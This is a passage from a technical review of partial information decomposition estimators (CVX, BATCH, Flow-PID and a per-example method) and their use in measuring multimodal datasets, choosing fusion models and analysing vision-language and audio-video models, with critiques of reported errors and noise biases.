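For XOR, neither coin alone carries any information about the output, so redundancy and uniqueness are both 0 and the whole bit is synergy. AND also depends on both inputs, but more than a third of its information is redundancy, because a 0 on either coin determines the output.

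### CVX: solving the problem exactly

The first of Liang's two estimators, CVX, stores $q$ as a three-dimensional table with one cell for each combination of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$. It searches for the table that leaves the most uncertainty about the target once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known. This is the same as minimising the joint information, because the target's own uncertainty is fixed.

The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima to get stuck in, but general-purpose software had struggled with it. Liang and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty in a form that specialised solvers accept:

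$$H_q(Y \mid X_1,X_2) = \log|\mathcal{Y}| - KL(q \,\|\, \tilde q), \qquad \tilde q(x_1,x_2,y) = \frac{q(x_1,x_2)}{|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels, and $KL$ measures how far $q$ is from a distribution that spreads the labels evenly. The solver has to make this distance as small as possible. (The paper prints "arg max" in front of it, which anyone writing their own version should change to a minimum.)

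CVX can handle about 100 values for each input and for the target. Photographs and sentences take far more, so the user first has to group the values. For real datasets, Liang and colleagues usually compressed each input and sorted it into 20 clusters. For simple numerical inputs, they used histogram bins. Very narrow bins inflate the estimates because most cells in the resulting table contain too few examples, while wide bins lose detail. CVX's answer is exact for the table, but the table may be a poor summary of the data.

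### BATCH: learning the pairing

BATCH avoids clustering by training neural networks to represent $q$. It works as follows:

1. The user trains two classifiers, each of which predicts the label from one input, and then freezes them.
2. BATCH takes a batch of examples, 256 in Liang's experiments. Two small encoder networks give every possible pairing of a first input with a second input a score for each label. The scores form a matrix for each label.
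3. A procedure called Sinkhorn's algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns until they match the predictions of the frozen classifiers. This keeps each input's relation to the target approximately as it was.
4. BATCH computes the joint information in the rescaled matrices, adjusts the encoders to reduce it, and repeats with new batches.

Estimating synergy also requires a classifier that takes both inputs, because its predictions are used to estimate the real joint information. If this classifier is weak, the synergy estimate is too low, but the redundancy and uniqueness estimates don't change. Liang and colleagues suggest trying stronger classifiers until the synergy estimate stops rising.

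There is an error in how the paper's appendix gets redundancy from the finished $q$. The printed formula is $R = I_q(X_1,X_2;Y)$, but that quantity equals $R + U_1 + U_2$. Suppose the target is a copy of the first input and the second input is an unrelated coin. The total information is 1 bit, all of it unique to the first input. The printed formulas give $U_1 = 1$ and $R = 1$, which add up to 2 bits. The consistency equations give the right answer:

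$$R = I(X_1;Y) - U_1 = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The mistake doesn't show up with AND and XOR, because they have no uniqueness. It seems to be only in the text, since the paper's BATCH results include datasets with 0.30 bits of uniqueness and no redundancy, which the printed formula could not produce.

CVX is the better choice when the inputs are already discrete, or when they cluster well, as image and text features from a good pretrained model often do. BATCH suits video, audio and sensor readings, where clustering loses too much information. BATCH still needs a finite set of labels, so users have to divide a continuous target into ranges first.

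### How accurate the estimates are

Both estimators gave the exact values for AND, OR and XOR in Liang's tests. Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, retested the estimators on logic functions with a little random noise. In one test, the second input's uniqueness and the synergy should both have been 0.5 bits. CVX's estimates were 0.49 and 0.50 bits. BATCH's were 0.37 and 0.55 bits, so its uniqueness estimate was about a quarter too low even on a very simple problem.

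Liang and colleagues also built larger synthetic datasets. They drew three random vectors of 50 numbers each, mixed one private vector and the shared vector into each input, and generated a yes-or-no label from whichever vectors they chose. A label that depends only on the shared vector should show pure redundancy, and a label that depends on one private vector should show pure uniqueness. They treated a label that depends on both private vectors as pure synergy. These are the estimates for the part that should contain all the information, in bits:

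| The label depends on | Part | CVX | BATCH | Assigned truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared vector | $R$ | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| The first private vector | $U_1$ | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| The second private vector | $U_2$ | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Both private vectors | $S$ | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

In all four cases the largest part is the expected one, but it is far smaller than the assigned true value. CVX made a more serious mistake on a mixed dataset where the second input contained everything relevant to the label. The true synergy was therefore zero, but CVX attributed 0.05 of its 0.12 bits to synergy, more than to any other part. Clustering is a likely cause, because if it blurs the two inputs differently, the two blurred copies together can be more informative than one, which looks like synergy.

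The assigned true values may be too high. Liang and colleagues trained models on each dataset, took the best test accuracy, and converted it into bits with a formula that gives an upper limit. The formula converts an accuracy of 75% into 0.58 bits, but if 75% is the best that any model could achieve on a balanced yes-or-no label, the information must lie between 0.19 and 0.50 bits. BATCH's total for the redundancy dataset was 0.33 bits and CVX's was 0.21, so both could be closer to the truth than the table suggests.

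The synergy row is also doubtful, because Liang and colleagues divided up the total according to which vectors went into the label. As the AND example shows, a label can need both inputs without being pure synergy. Their label depends on whether an average over the two private vectors passes a threshold, so each input alone probably carries some information about it. CVX estimated 0.07 bits of redundancy in this dataset and BATCH estimated 0.11, and these may not be errors.

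I would trust the estimates to identify a clearly dominant part, but I would give little weight to a difference of a few hundredths of a bit. Liang and colleagues also recommend using the values for relative comparison.

### The same data in different coordinates

Even a perfect estimate depends on how the user divides the data into inputs. Liang and colleagues show this with two round clouds of points in a plane. The inputs are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the target is the cloud it came from. If the centres of the clouds lie on the horizontal axis, all the information about the target is unique to the horizontal coordinate. If they lie on a diagonal, the two coordinates are equally informative, and all the information is redundant or synergistic.

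When the same points are described by their distance from the origin and their angle, almost all the information becomes unique to the angle, wherever the centres lie. Liang and colleagues also tried a variant in which the angle covers only half a turn and the distance can be negative. In that variant, the redundancy is zero and the angle has no unique information. The points, the labels and the total information are the same in every version.

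The choice of inputs matters less for a photograph and a sentence, which nobody would mix together before treating them as two inputs. It matters more for sensors, where an engineer might record a position in more than one form. A result such as "this task has high synergy" describes a task with a particular choice of inputs.

Recoding each input separately doesn't change the split between redundancy, uniqueness and synergy if the recoding is reversible. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) prove this for continuous data in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*. Switching to distance and direction does change the split, because each new input combines both of the old ones.

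### An estimator that uses normalizing flows

Zhao and colleagues, who include Liang, use this fact to build an estimator called Flow-PID. It trains a reversible neural network, called a normalizing flow, for each input and another for the target, so that each input and the target together approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. For Gaussian data, each input is a linear function of the target plus noise, so re-pairing the inputs only changes how the two noise terms correlate. The best re-pairing is then also Gaussian, which earlier researchers had assumed without proof. This makes the final calculation fast, and accurate to within $10^{-12}$ in tests with known answers.

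The weak point is the conversion to Gaussian form. Liang's synthetic datasets include four that are each meant to contain only one kind of information. On the corresponding datasets, Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.51 bits of redundancy, 0.49 and 0.51 bits of uniqueness, and 0.30 bits of synergy. All four estimates are much closer to the assigned true values than those from CVX or BATCH. But the assigned values are upper limits, and if the best possible accuracy is 75%, 0.51 bits of redundancy is slightly too high.

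A better test starts with Gaussian data whose exact decomposition is known, then distorts each variable with cubes and cube roots, which leaves the decomposition unchanged. With two-dimensional inputs, Flow-PID found 0.62 bits of redundancy instead of 0.79, 0.91 bits of uniqueness in the first input instead of 1.46, and 0.11 bits of synergy instead of 0.18. With 256-dimensional inputs, it found 3.79 bits of redundancy instead of 7.85. It correctly identified the largest part in both cases, but most of its estimates were too low. BATCH could not run on this data because the target was continuous.

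Flow-PID can also overestimate. On yes-or-no questions from VQA 2.0, its four parts add up to 1.24 bits, although a yes-or-no answer can't contain more than 1 bit, possibly because the method treats the label as continuous, which removes that limit. I would use Flow-PID for continuous targets, and check its total against the label's entropy when the labels are discrete.

### An estimate for each example

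CVX, BATCH and Flow-PID describe a whole dataset, whereas the estimator from Yang and colleagues gives values for each example. For a single example, an input can carry negative information about the target, because it can be misleading. Yang and colleagues split this information into two nonnegative terms, $-\log p(x)$ and $-\log p(x \mid y)$. For each term they take the smaller of the two inputs' values, and then they subtract:

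$$r = \min_i\big[-\log p(x_i)\big] - \min_i\big[-\log p(x_i \mid y)\big].$$

The other parts follow from the consistency equations. The method is much faster because it doesn't need to search over pairings. It took about eight minutes on a dataset with 101 kinds of food, while BATCH, which has to build a matrix for every label, took more than 16 hours.

Averages over groups of examples then show which groups contain the most of each kind of information. In a collection of videos with sound, redundancy was highest for playing the organ, which is easy both to see and to hear. Pushing a lawnmower ranked highest for information unique to the picture, and blowing one's nose for information unique to the sound.

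Yang and colleagues report values very close to the true ones on noisy logic functions and mixtures of Gaussians, and closer overall than those from CVX and BATCH. But they took the true values for the logic functions from Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, which differs from their own. For AND without noise, Yang and colleagues' definition gives $R = 0.56$, $U_1 = U_2 = -0.25$ and $S = 0.75$. It should give the same values for OR, which is AND with the zeros and ones swapped. Yet they report 0.31 bits of redundancy for OR with a little noise, as Bertschinger and colleagues' definition would give. Either the noise or the approximation in their estimator must account for the difference, so the close match is less convincing evidence of accuracy.

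### Which definition is right

Both answers for AND satisfy the consistency equations, so the disagreement is about how to define redundancy, uniqueness and synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition never gives negative amounts, which makes its results easier to interpret. Negative uniqueness makes more sense for single examples, where an input can be misleading.

Their definition awkwardly finds 0.31 bits of redundancy between the two coins in AND, even though the coins are independent. One defense is that redundancy concerns the target, and each coin reduces uncertainty about the target in the same way. Anyone who thinks redundant inputs must share information with each other will want another definition.

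Liang and colleagues compared three older measures, including Williams and Beer's, on their synthetic data. On the dataset with pure redundancy, Williams and Beer's measure assigned almost half of the information to uniqueness. The other two gave negative values for some parts. This supports Liang's choice of definition, though the totals also varied between methods, so some of the differences may come from estimation. Zhao and colleagues justify the same choice by saying that it fits multimodal applications and has helped people select models. These are good practical reasons to use the definition, but they don't settle the theoretical dispute.

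Many datasets have three modalities, such as words, voice and face. Liang and colleagues estimated PID separately for each pair in these datasets, which can miss information that only all three modalities together provide. Suppose three fair coins each show 0 or 1, and the target is 1 when an odd number of them show 1. Any two coins carry no information about the target, so all three pairwise analyses would give zeros, although the three coins together determine it. Pairwise results also can't be added up, because information that all three inputs share appears as redundancy in every pair. A full decomposition would need separate parts for information that two inputs share but the third lacks, and for information that one input supplies alone and the other two supply only in combination. Yang and colleagues say that their approach extends to more modalities, but CVX, BATCH and Flow-PID all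 work with two.

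## Using the measurements to describe data and choose models

PID can help a practitioner measure a dataset, measure what trained models have learned from it, and choose a type of model that suits the data. Liang and colleagues tried all three in 2023, mostly on small fusion models, which encode each modality separately and then combine the results. Other researchers have since applied the same measurements to large vision-language models.

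### Measuring a dataset

These are some of the estimates for real datasets, in bits:

| Dataset | Task | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Predictions from hospital records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 |
| AV-MNIST | Recognising digits from images and sound | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| ENRICO | Classifying app designs | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| MUSTARD | Detecting sarcasm in television clips | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

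Most of this is what one would expect. Synergy is about 65% of the total for sarcasm, and one modality supplies most of the information in MIMIC and AV-MNIST. (MUSTARD has words, voice and video, so its figures are averages over three pairs.)

The MIMIC result helps show whether models trained on MIMIC rely on cross-modal interactions, which MultiViz's gradients couldn't settle. Liang and colleagues later trained eight types of model on MIMIC and estimated at most 0.01 bits of synergy in their predictions. All eight reached 91% or 92% accuracy, including one that simply averages a prediction from each modality. This is much better evidence that cross-modal interactions matter little on MIMIC.

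The best-known figures are for questions about images, where CVX attributes 75% of the information to synergy on VQA 2.0 and 83% on CLEVR. The printed values add up to 6.58 and 6.19. These can't be in bits, because Liang and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions, whose answers contain at most 1 bit each. One caption gives the scale as thousandths, so the totals are about 0.007 and 0.006 bits. After clustering, the images and questions carried almost no information about the answers.

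With totals this small, sampling noise matters. Even if the inputs had nothing to do with the answer, some cells of CVX's table would contain more yeses than noes by chance, which looks like information. For $N$ examples, the expected amount is roughly

$$\frac{(\text{input combinations} - 1)(\text{labels} - 1)}{2N \ln 2}.$$

With 20 clusters per input there are 400 combinations, so 80,000 yes-or-no questions would give about 0.0036 bits from noise alone, and nearly all of it would count as synergy. VQA 2.0's validation set has 214,354 questions of all kinds, so noise could plausibly explain a large part of the 0.0049 bits of synergy that CVX found.

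BATCH estimated 0.49 bits of information on VQA 2.0, a third of it synergy, but only 0.06 bits on CLEVR, half of it synergy. Yet some models answer almost every CLEVR question correctly, so if yes and no are about equally common, the image and question together must carry close to one bit of information about the answer. BATCH's classifier was probably too weak to extract it. CLEVR very likely has high synergy, since neither input is much use alone, but these proportions are poor evidence for it.

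The estimates for MOSEI, a dataset of opinion videos, don't match the models' accuracy. Adding redundancy and uniqueness within each pair of modalities gives 1.00 bits for the video, about 0.30 for the words and 0.26 for the voice. But most models that used words and voice reached about 80% accuracy, while those that used video and voice never got above 65%. Either the estimate for video is badly wrong or the table swaps the labels for video and words. Comparing the estimates with the accuracy of single-modality models would be a useful check on any new dataset.

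### Comparing the estimates with human judgement

Nobody knows the true decomposition of a real dataset, so Liang and colleagues asked people to estimate it. Three annotators saw both modalities and the correct label, and rated redundancy, the uniqueness of each modality, and synergy from 0 to 5. They rated 50 items per dataset according to the main text, but 10 according to the appendix. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to add up to the PID total.

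They report that annotators and PID agreed on the largest component for four of six datasets. Their table shows only three matches, because the annotators rated redundancy highest on MOSEI and PID did not.

The annotators also agreed less within some datasets than the overall figures suggest. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.7 for each of the four ratings over all the datasets. But on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, it was −0.14 for uniqueness of the words and −0.03 for synergy, and on MUSTARD it was −0.08 and −0.04. These values are at or below what chance would give. The overall figure can still be high because people easily agree that questions about images need both inputs and that video clips often don't. Agreement about these kinds of dataset doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular joke depends on the speaker's face.

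Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, looked for a better way to question annotators. They gave 50 items from each of five datasets to 12 annotators, in groups of three. One group rated the four parts directly, and its agreement (alpha) was between 0.43 and 0.54. The other groups did the original task instead, such as saying how sarcastic a clip was. Some annotators saw either one modality or both from the start. Others saw one modality, answered, then saw the second and said whether their answer had changed. The researchers ran PID on these answers, treating the two single-modality answers as the inputs and the answer from both as the target.

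Agreement on the answers was higher, at about 0.7 once people had seen both modalities. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend collecting answers before and after people see the second modality for subjective tasks such as detecting humour, and direct ratings for objective ones such as questions about images. Even on the objective tasks, one annotator thought the information was in the image and the question only selected it, while the other two called this synergy. Both descriptions are reasonable for a question such as "what colour is the banana?"

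Applying PID to annotators' answers also gives different results for sarcasm than BATCH does. For video and words, the answers gave 0.36 bits unique to the words and 0.32 bits of synergy in one version, and 0.21 and 0.16 in the other. BATCH estimated 0.34 bits of synergy for the same pair and almost no uniqueness. People may recognise sarcasm in a script more easily than a classifier trained on a dataset of 690 clips does. If so, some of the synergy BATCH estimated is information in the words that its single-modality classifier missed.

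### Measuring what a model has learned

Liang and colleagues ran PID again on their synthetic datasets, replacing the correct labels with the predictions of ten types of model. The models captured an average of 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of uniqueness and 0.21 of synergy, each measured on the dataset built around that kind of information.

The researchers conclude that synergy is the hardest to learn. Accuracy doesn't clearly support this, since it averaged 68% on both the uniqueness and the synergy datasets. The synergy dataset also seems to contain some redundancy, so even a perfect model's predictions might not be purely synergistic. Comparing models is more informative. A multimodal transformer captured 0.29 bits of synergy, but so did a model that just joined the two inputs end to end at the start.

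A model that averages separate predictions from the two inputs still showed 0.13 bits of synergy, even though its scores have no cross-modal interaction by MultiViz's definition. The two measures differ because PID is computed from the model's final label, not its scores. Suppose each input contributes 0 or 1 and the model outputs "yes" only if the total is 2. The total is a sum, but the output is the AND function, which has 0.5 bits of synergy. So a model can have a high synergy estimate even if it combines its inputs in a simple way.

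PID also helps predict how much accuracy is lost when a modality is missing. The correlation between a modality's uniqueness and this loss was 0.8. Removing some modalities with little uniqueness also reduced accuracy considerably. Among modalities with at most 0.05 bits of uniqueness, the loss had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy. These results are close to what the definitions imply, because the information lost with the first input is exactly $U_1 + S$. This agreement suggests that the estimates track something real, and they could help a hospital decide which sensor needs a backup.

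### Choosing a model

For a new dataset, Liang and colleagues first divide each PID value by the total, which gives shares $\hat I$. They then find the most similar of their ten synthetic datasets by adding up the differences:

$$s(D, D') = \sum_{I \in \{R, U_1, U_2, S\}} \left| \hat I_D - \hat I_{D'} \right|.$$

The recommended models are the three that did best on that synthetic dataset. On six real datasets, they reached 95% to 100% of the highest accuracy of any tested model.

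One of the six, MAPS, contains six months of smartphone data from 17 adolescents, including some who had recently attempted suicide. The participants rated their mood every morning, and the researchers grouped the ratings into negative, neutral and positive. The number of samples is 844 in the main text but 1,641 in the appendix. For typed words and keystroke timing, CVX estimated 0.12 bits of redundancy, 0.04 bits unique to the keystrokes and 0.40 bits of synergy, or shares of 21%, 7% and 71%. The closest match was the synthetic synergy dataset, for which CVX estimated shares of 32%, 5% and 64%. The differences between the two sets of shares add up to about 21 percentage points.

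The three recommended models were tensor fusion, which multiplies every feature of one modality by every feature of the other (57% accuracy); a version that also keeps the separate features (51%); and a model that learns to reconstruct its inputs (52%). These were the three highest accuracies among the ten models, with a tie for third place. Always guessing "positive" would give 44%.

The recommendation worked, but the measurement behind it is doubtful. With so few samples, chance alone could produce several tenths of a bit of apparent synergy if the researchers used their usual 20 clusters per input, so the 0.40 bits might be mostly noise.

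The recommendation also doesn't depend much on PID. The same three models performed best, allowing for ties, on all four synthetic datasets built around a single kind of information, so someone who always tried those three would often make the same choice without measuring anything.

Liang and colleagues don't compare their method with a fixed or random choice of models. The headline percentages evidently count the best of the three recommendations, since MAPS scores 100% even though two of its three models fell well short of the best. The appendix lists the accuracy of eight models on most of the real datasets, which allows a rough comparison. On MIMIC, any model would get about 99% of the best accuracy. On ENRICO, where accuracies run from 30% to 56%, the best of three models picked at random would average 94%, while PID's choice scored 100%. On MUSTARD, random picks would average 97% or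 98%, depending on the pair of modalities, and PID's choice scored 95%.

The MUSTARD results are also a problem for the paper's practical advice to try tensors, multiplicative interactions or attention when synergy is high. For voice and words, simple averaging reached 70% accuracy and tensor fusion 59%. PID may still narrow the choice of models when training them all takes too much compute, but these results don't show that it does so better than a sensible default.

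The other two case studies compare PID results with what was already known about a task. In pathology, synergy was higher for pancreatic cancer than for a type of brain tumour (0.15 against 0.02 bits), and earlier work had found that combining tissue images with genetic data helped more for pancreatic cancer. In a simulated robot task, BATCH estimated that nearly all the useful information was either only in the camera images or shared between them and the other modality, and adding that modality didn't improve the model.

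### Large vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMBench for general reasoning, POPE for whether an object is present, Reefknot for relations between objects, and PMC-VQA for medical images. BATCH needs a finite set of labels, which multiple choice provides, so the study doesn't cover open-ended answers.

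For each question, the researchers record the model's probabilities for the possible answers once with both inputs, once with noise in place of the question, and once with noise in place of the image. The noise has the same mean and spread as the model's normal internal representations of the input it replaces. If the model gives the listed answers very little probability, they treat it as having no preference. BATCH then decomposes the information about the model's own answers, without using the correct answers.

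Redundancy and information unique to the image were usually small, so the study concentrates on synergy and on $U_2$, the information unique to the text. The table gives correlations across the 26 models:

| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text uniqueness and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
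| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues call the first two datasets synergy-driven and the other two knowledge-driven. The first label fits well because models with more synergy are clearly more accurate on those datasets. The second fits less well because text uniqueness doesn't predict accuracy any better than synergy does on either of the other two.

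The last column shows how much accuracy dropped when the researchers removed the image. The results confirm that models with high synergy depend more on the image. But the test isn't fully independent of the PID estimate, which already uses predictions made without the real image. It also can't separate synergy from information unique to the image, because removing the image removes both.

The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families consistently had relatively high synergy, while the Gemma 3 and Cambrian families relied more on the text. On MMBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had 1.11 bits of synergy and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had 0.17. These figures barely changed when the researchers summarised the inputs differently or moved the threshold for ignoring unlikely answers.

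Xiu and colleagues also tracked synergy during training and across layers. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while the model learned to align images with language, and rose in the next stage, when the model trained on instructions about images. In several models, synergy emerged in the middle and later layers and jumped at the last one. The method for reading intermediate layers didn't give meaningful predictions for two of the six models, so this pattern across layers may not be general.

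The main weakness is the use of noise. PID assumes that all predictions come from one joint distribution, in which the prediction from a question alone is the average over the images that might accompany it. A model's prediction when it receives noise may not match that average. In one example, Gemma 3 strongly favoured "Vermont" from the text alone but correctly answered "Massachusetts" when given the map. The estimate shows no synergy, even though the image changed the answer. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the image overriding a mistaken prediction from the text without any fusion. It could also be an artefact of how the model responds to noise, and they acknowledge that their single-input predictions are approximate.

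### Models that also hear

Models that take video, sound and text have three inputs, but BATCH can only handle two. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, deal with this by keeping the text instruction fixed. They decompose only what the video $V$ and audio $A$ add to the answer $Y$ for someone who already has the text $T$:

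$$I(Y;V,A \mid T) = U_{\mathrm{vis}} + U_{\mathrm{aud}} + R_{\mathrm{sens}} + S_{\mathrm{av}}.$$

This suits a model that follows instructions, because the text sets the task and the other inputs supply the evidence. It avoids the many extra terms of a full three-way decomposition, but it can't show how much the text contributes.

Fang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and one VITA-1.5 model on questions about music videos. Even when a question was designed to require both video and audio, most of the information came from one of them alone, more often the video. They checked this by swapping the video or the audio between examples, since a model that uses the audio should do worse when given the wrong audio. The swaps confirmed that the models depended more on the video. Swapping an input is a stronger check than removing it because the model still receives real video and real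 audio.

They also applied the two-input method to 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks and broadly reproduced the patterns that Xiu and colleagues had found. Both studies use the BATCH estimator and noise, so the same errors could affect both.

In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues used PID to weight the training examples for a vision-language model. They first measured how much more certain the model was with both inputs than with the better one alone. If the image alone leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, the question alone leaves 1.2 and the two together leave 0.3, the gain is 0.9 bits. They reduced this score if the example already showed high synergy or the model relied heavily on the text. The highest-scoring examples counted three times as much as usual in training, and those where the model relied most on the text counted half as much.

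This improved reasoning and the ability to link words to parts of an image, compared with ordinary fine-tuning and other ways of weighting the examples. The benefit varied by model, and Fang and colleagues call the evidence initial. Still, this is a harder test of PID than a correlation with accuracy, because the measurements have to identify examples that improve the model.
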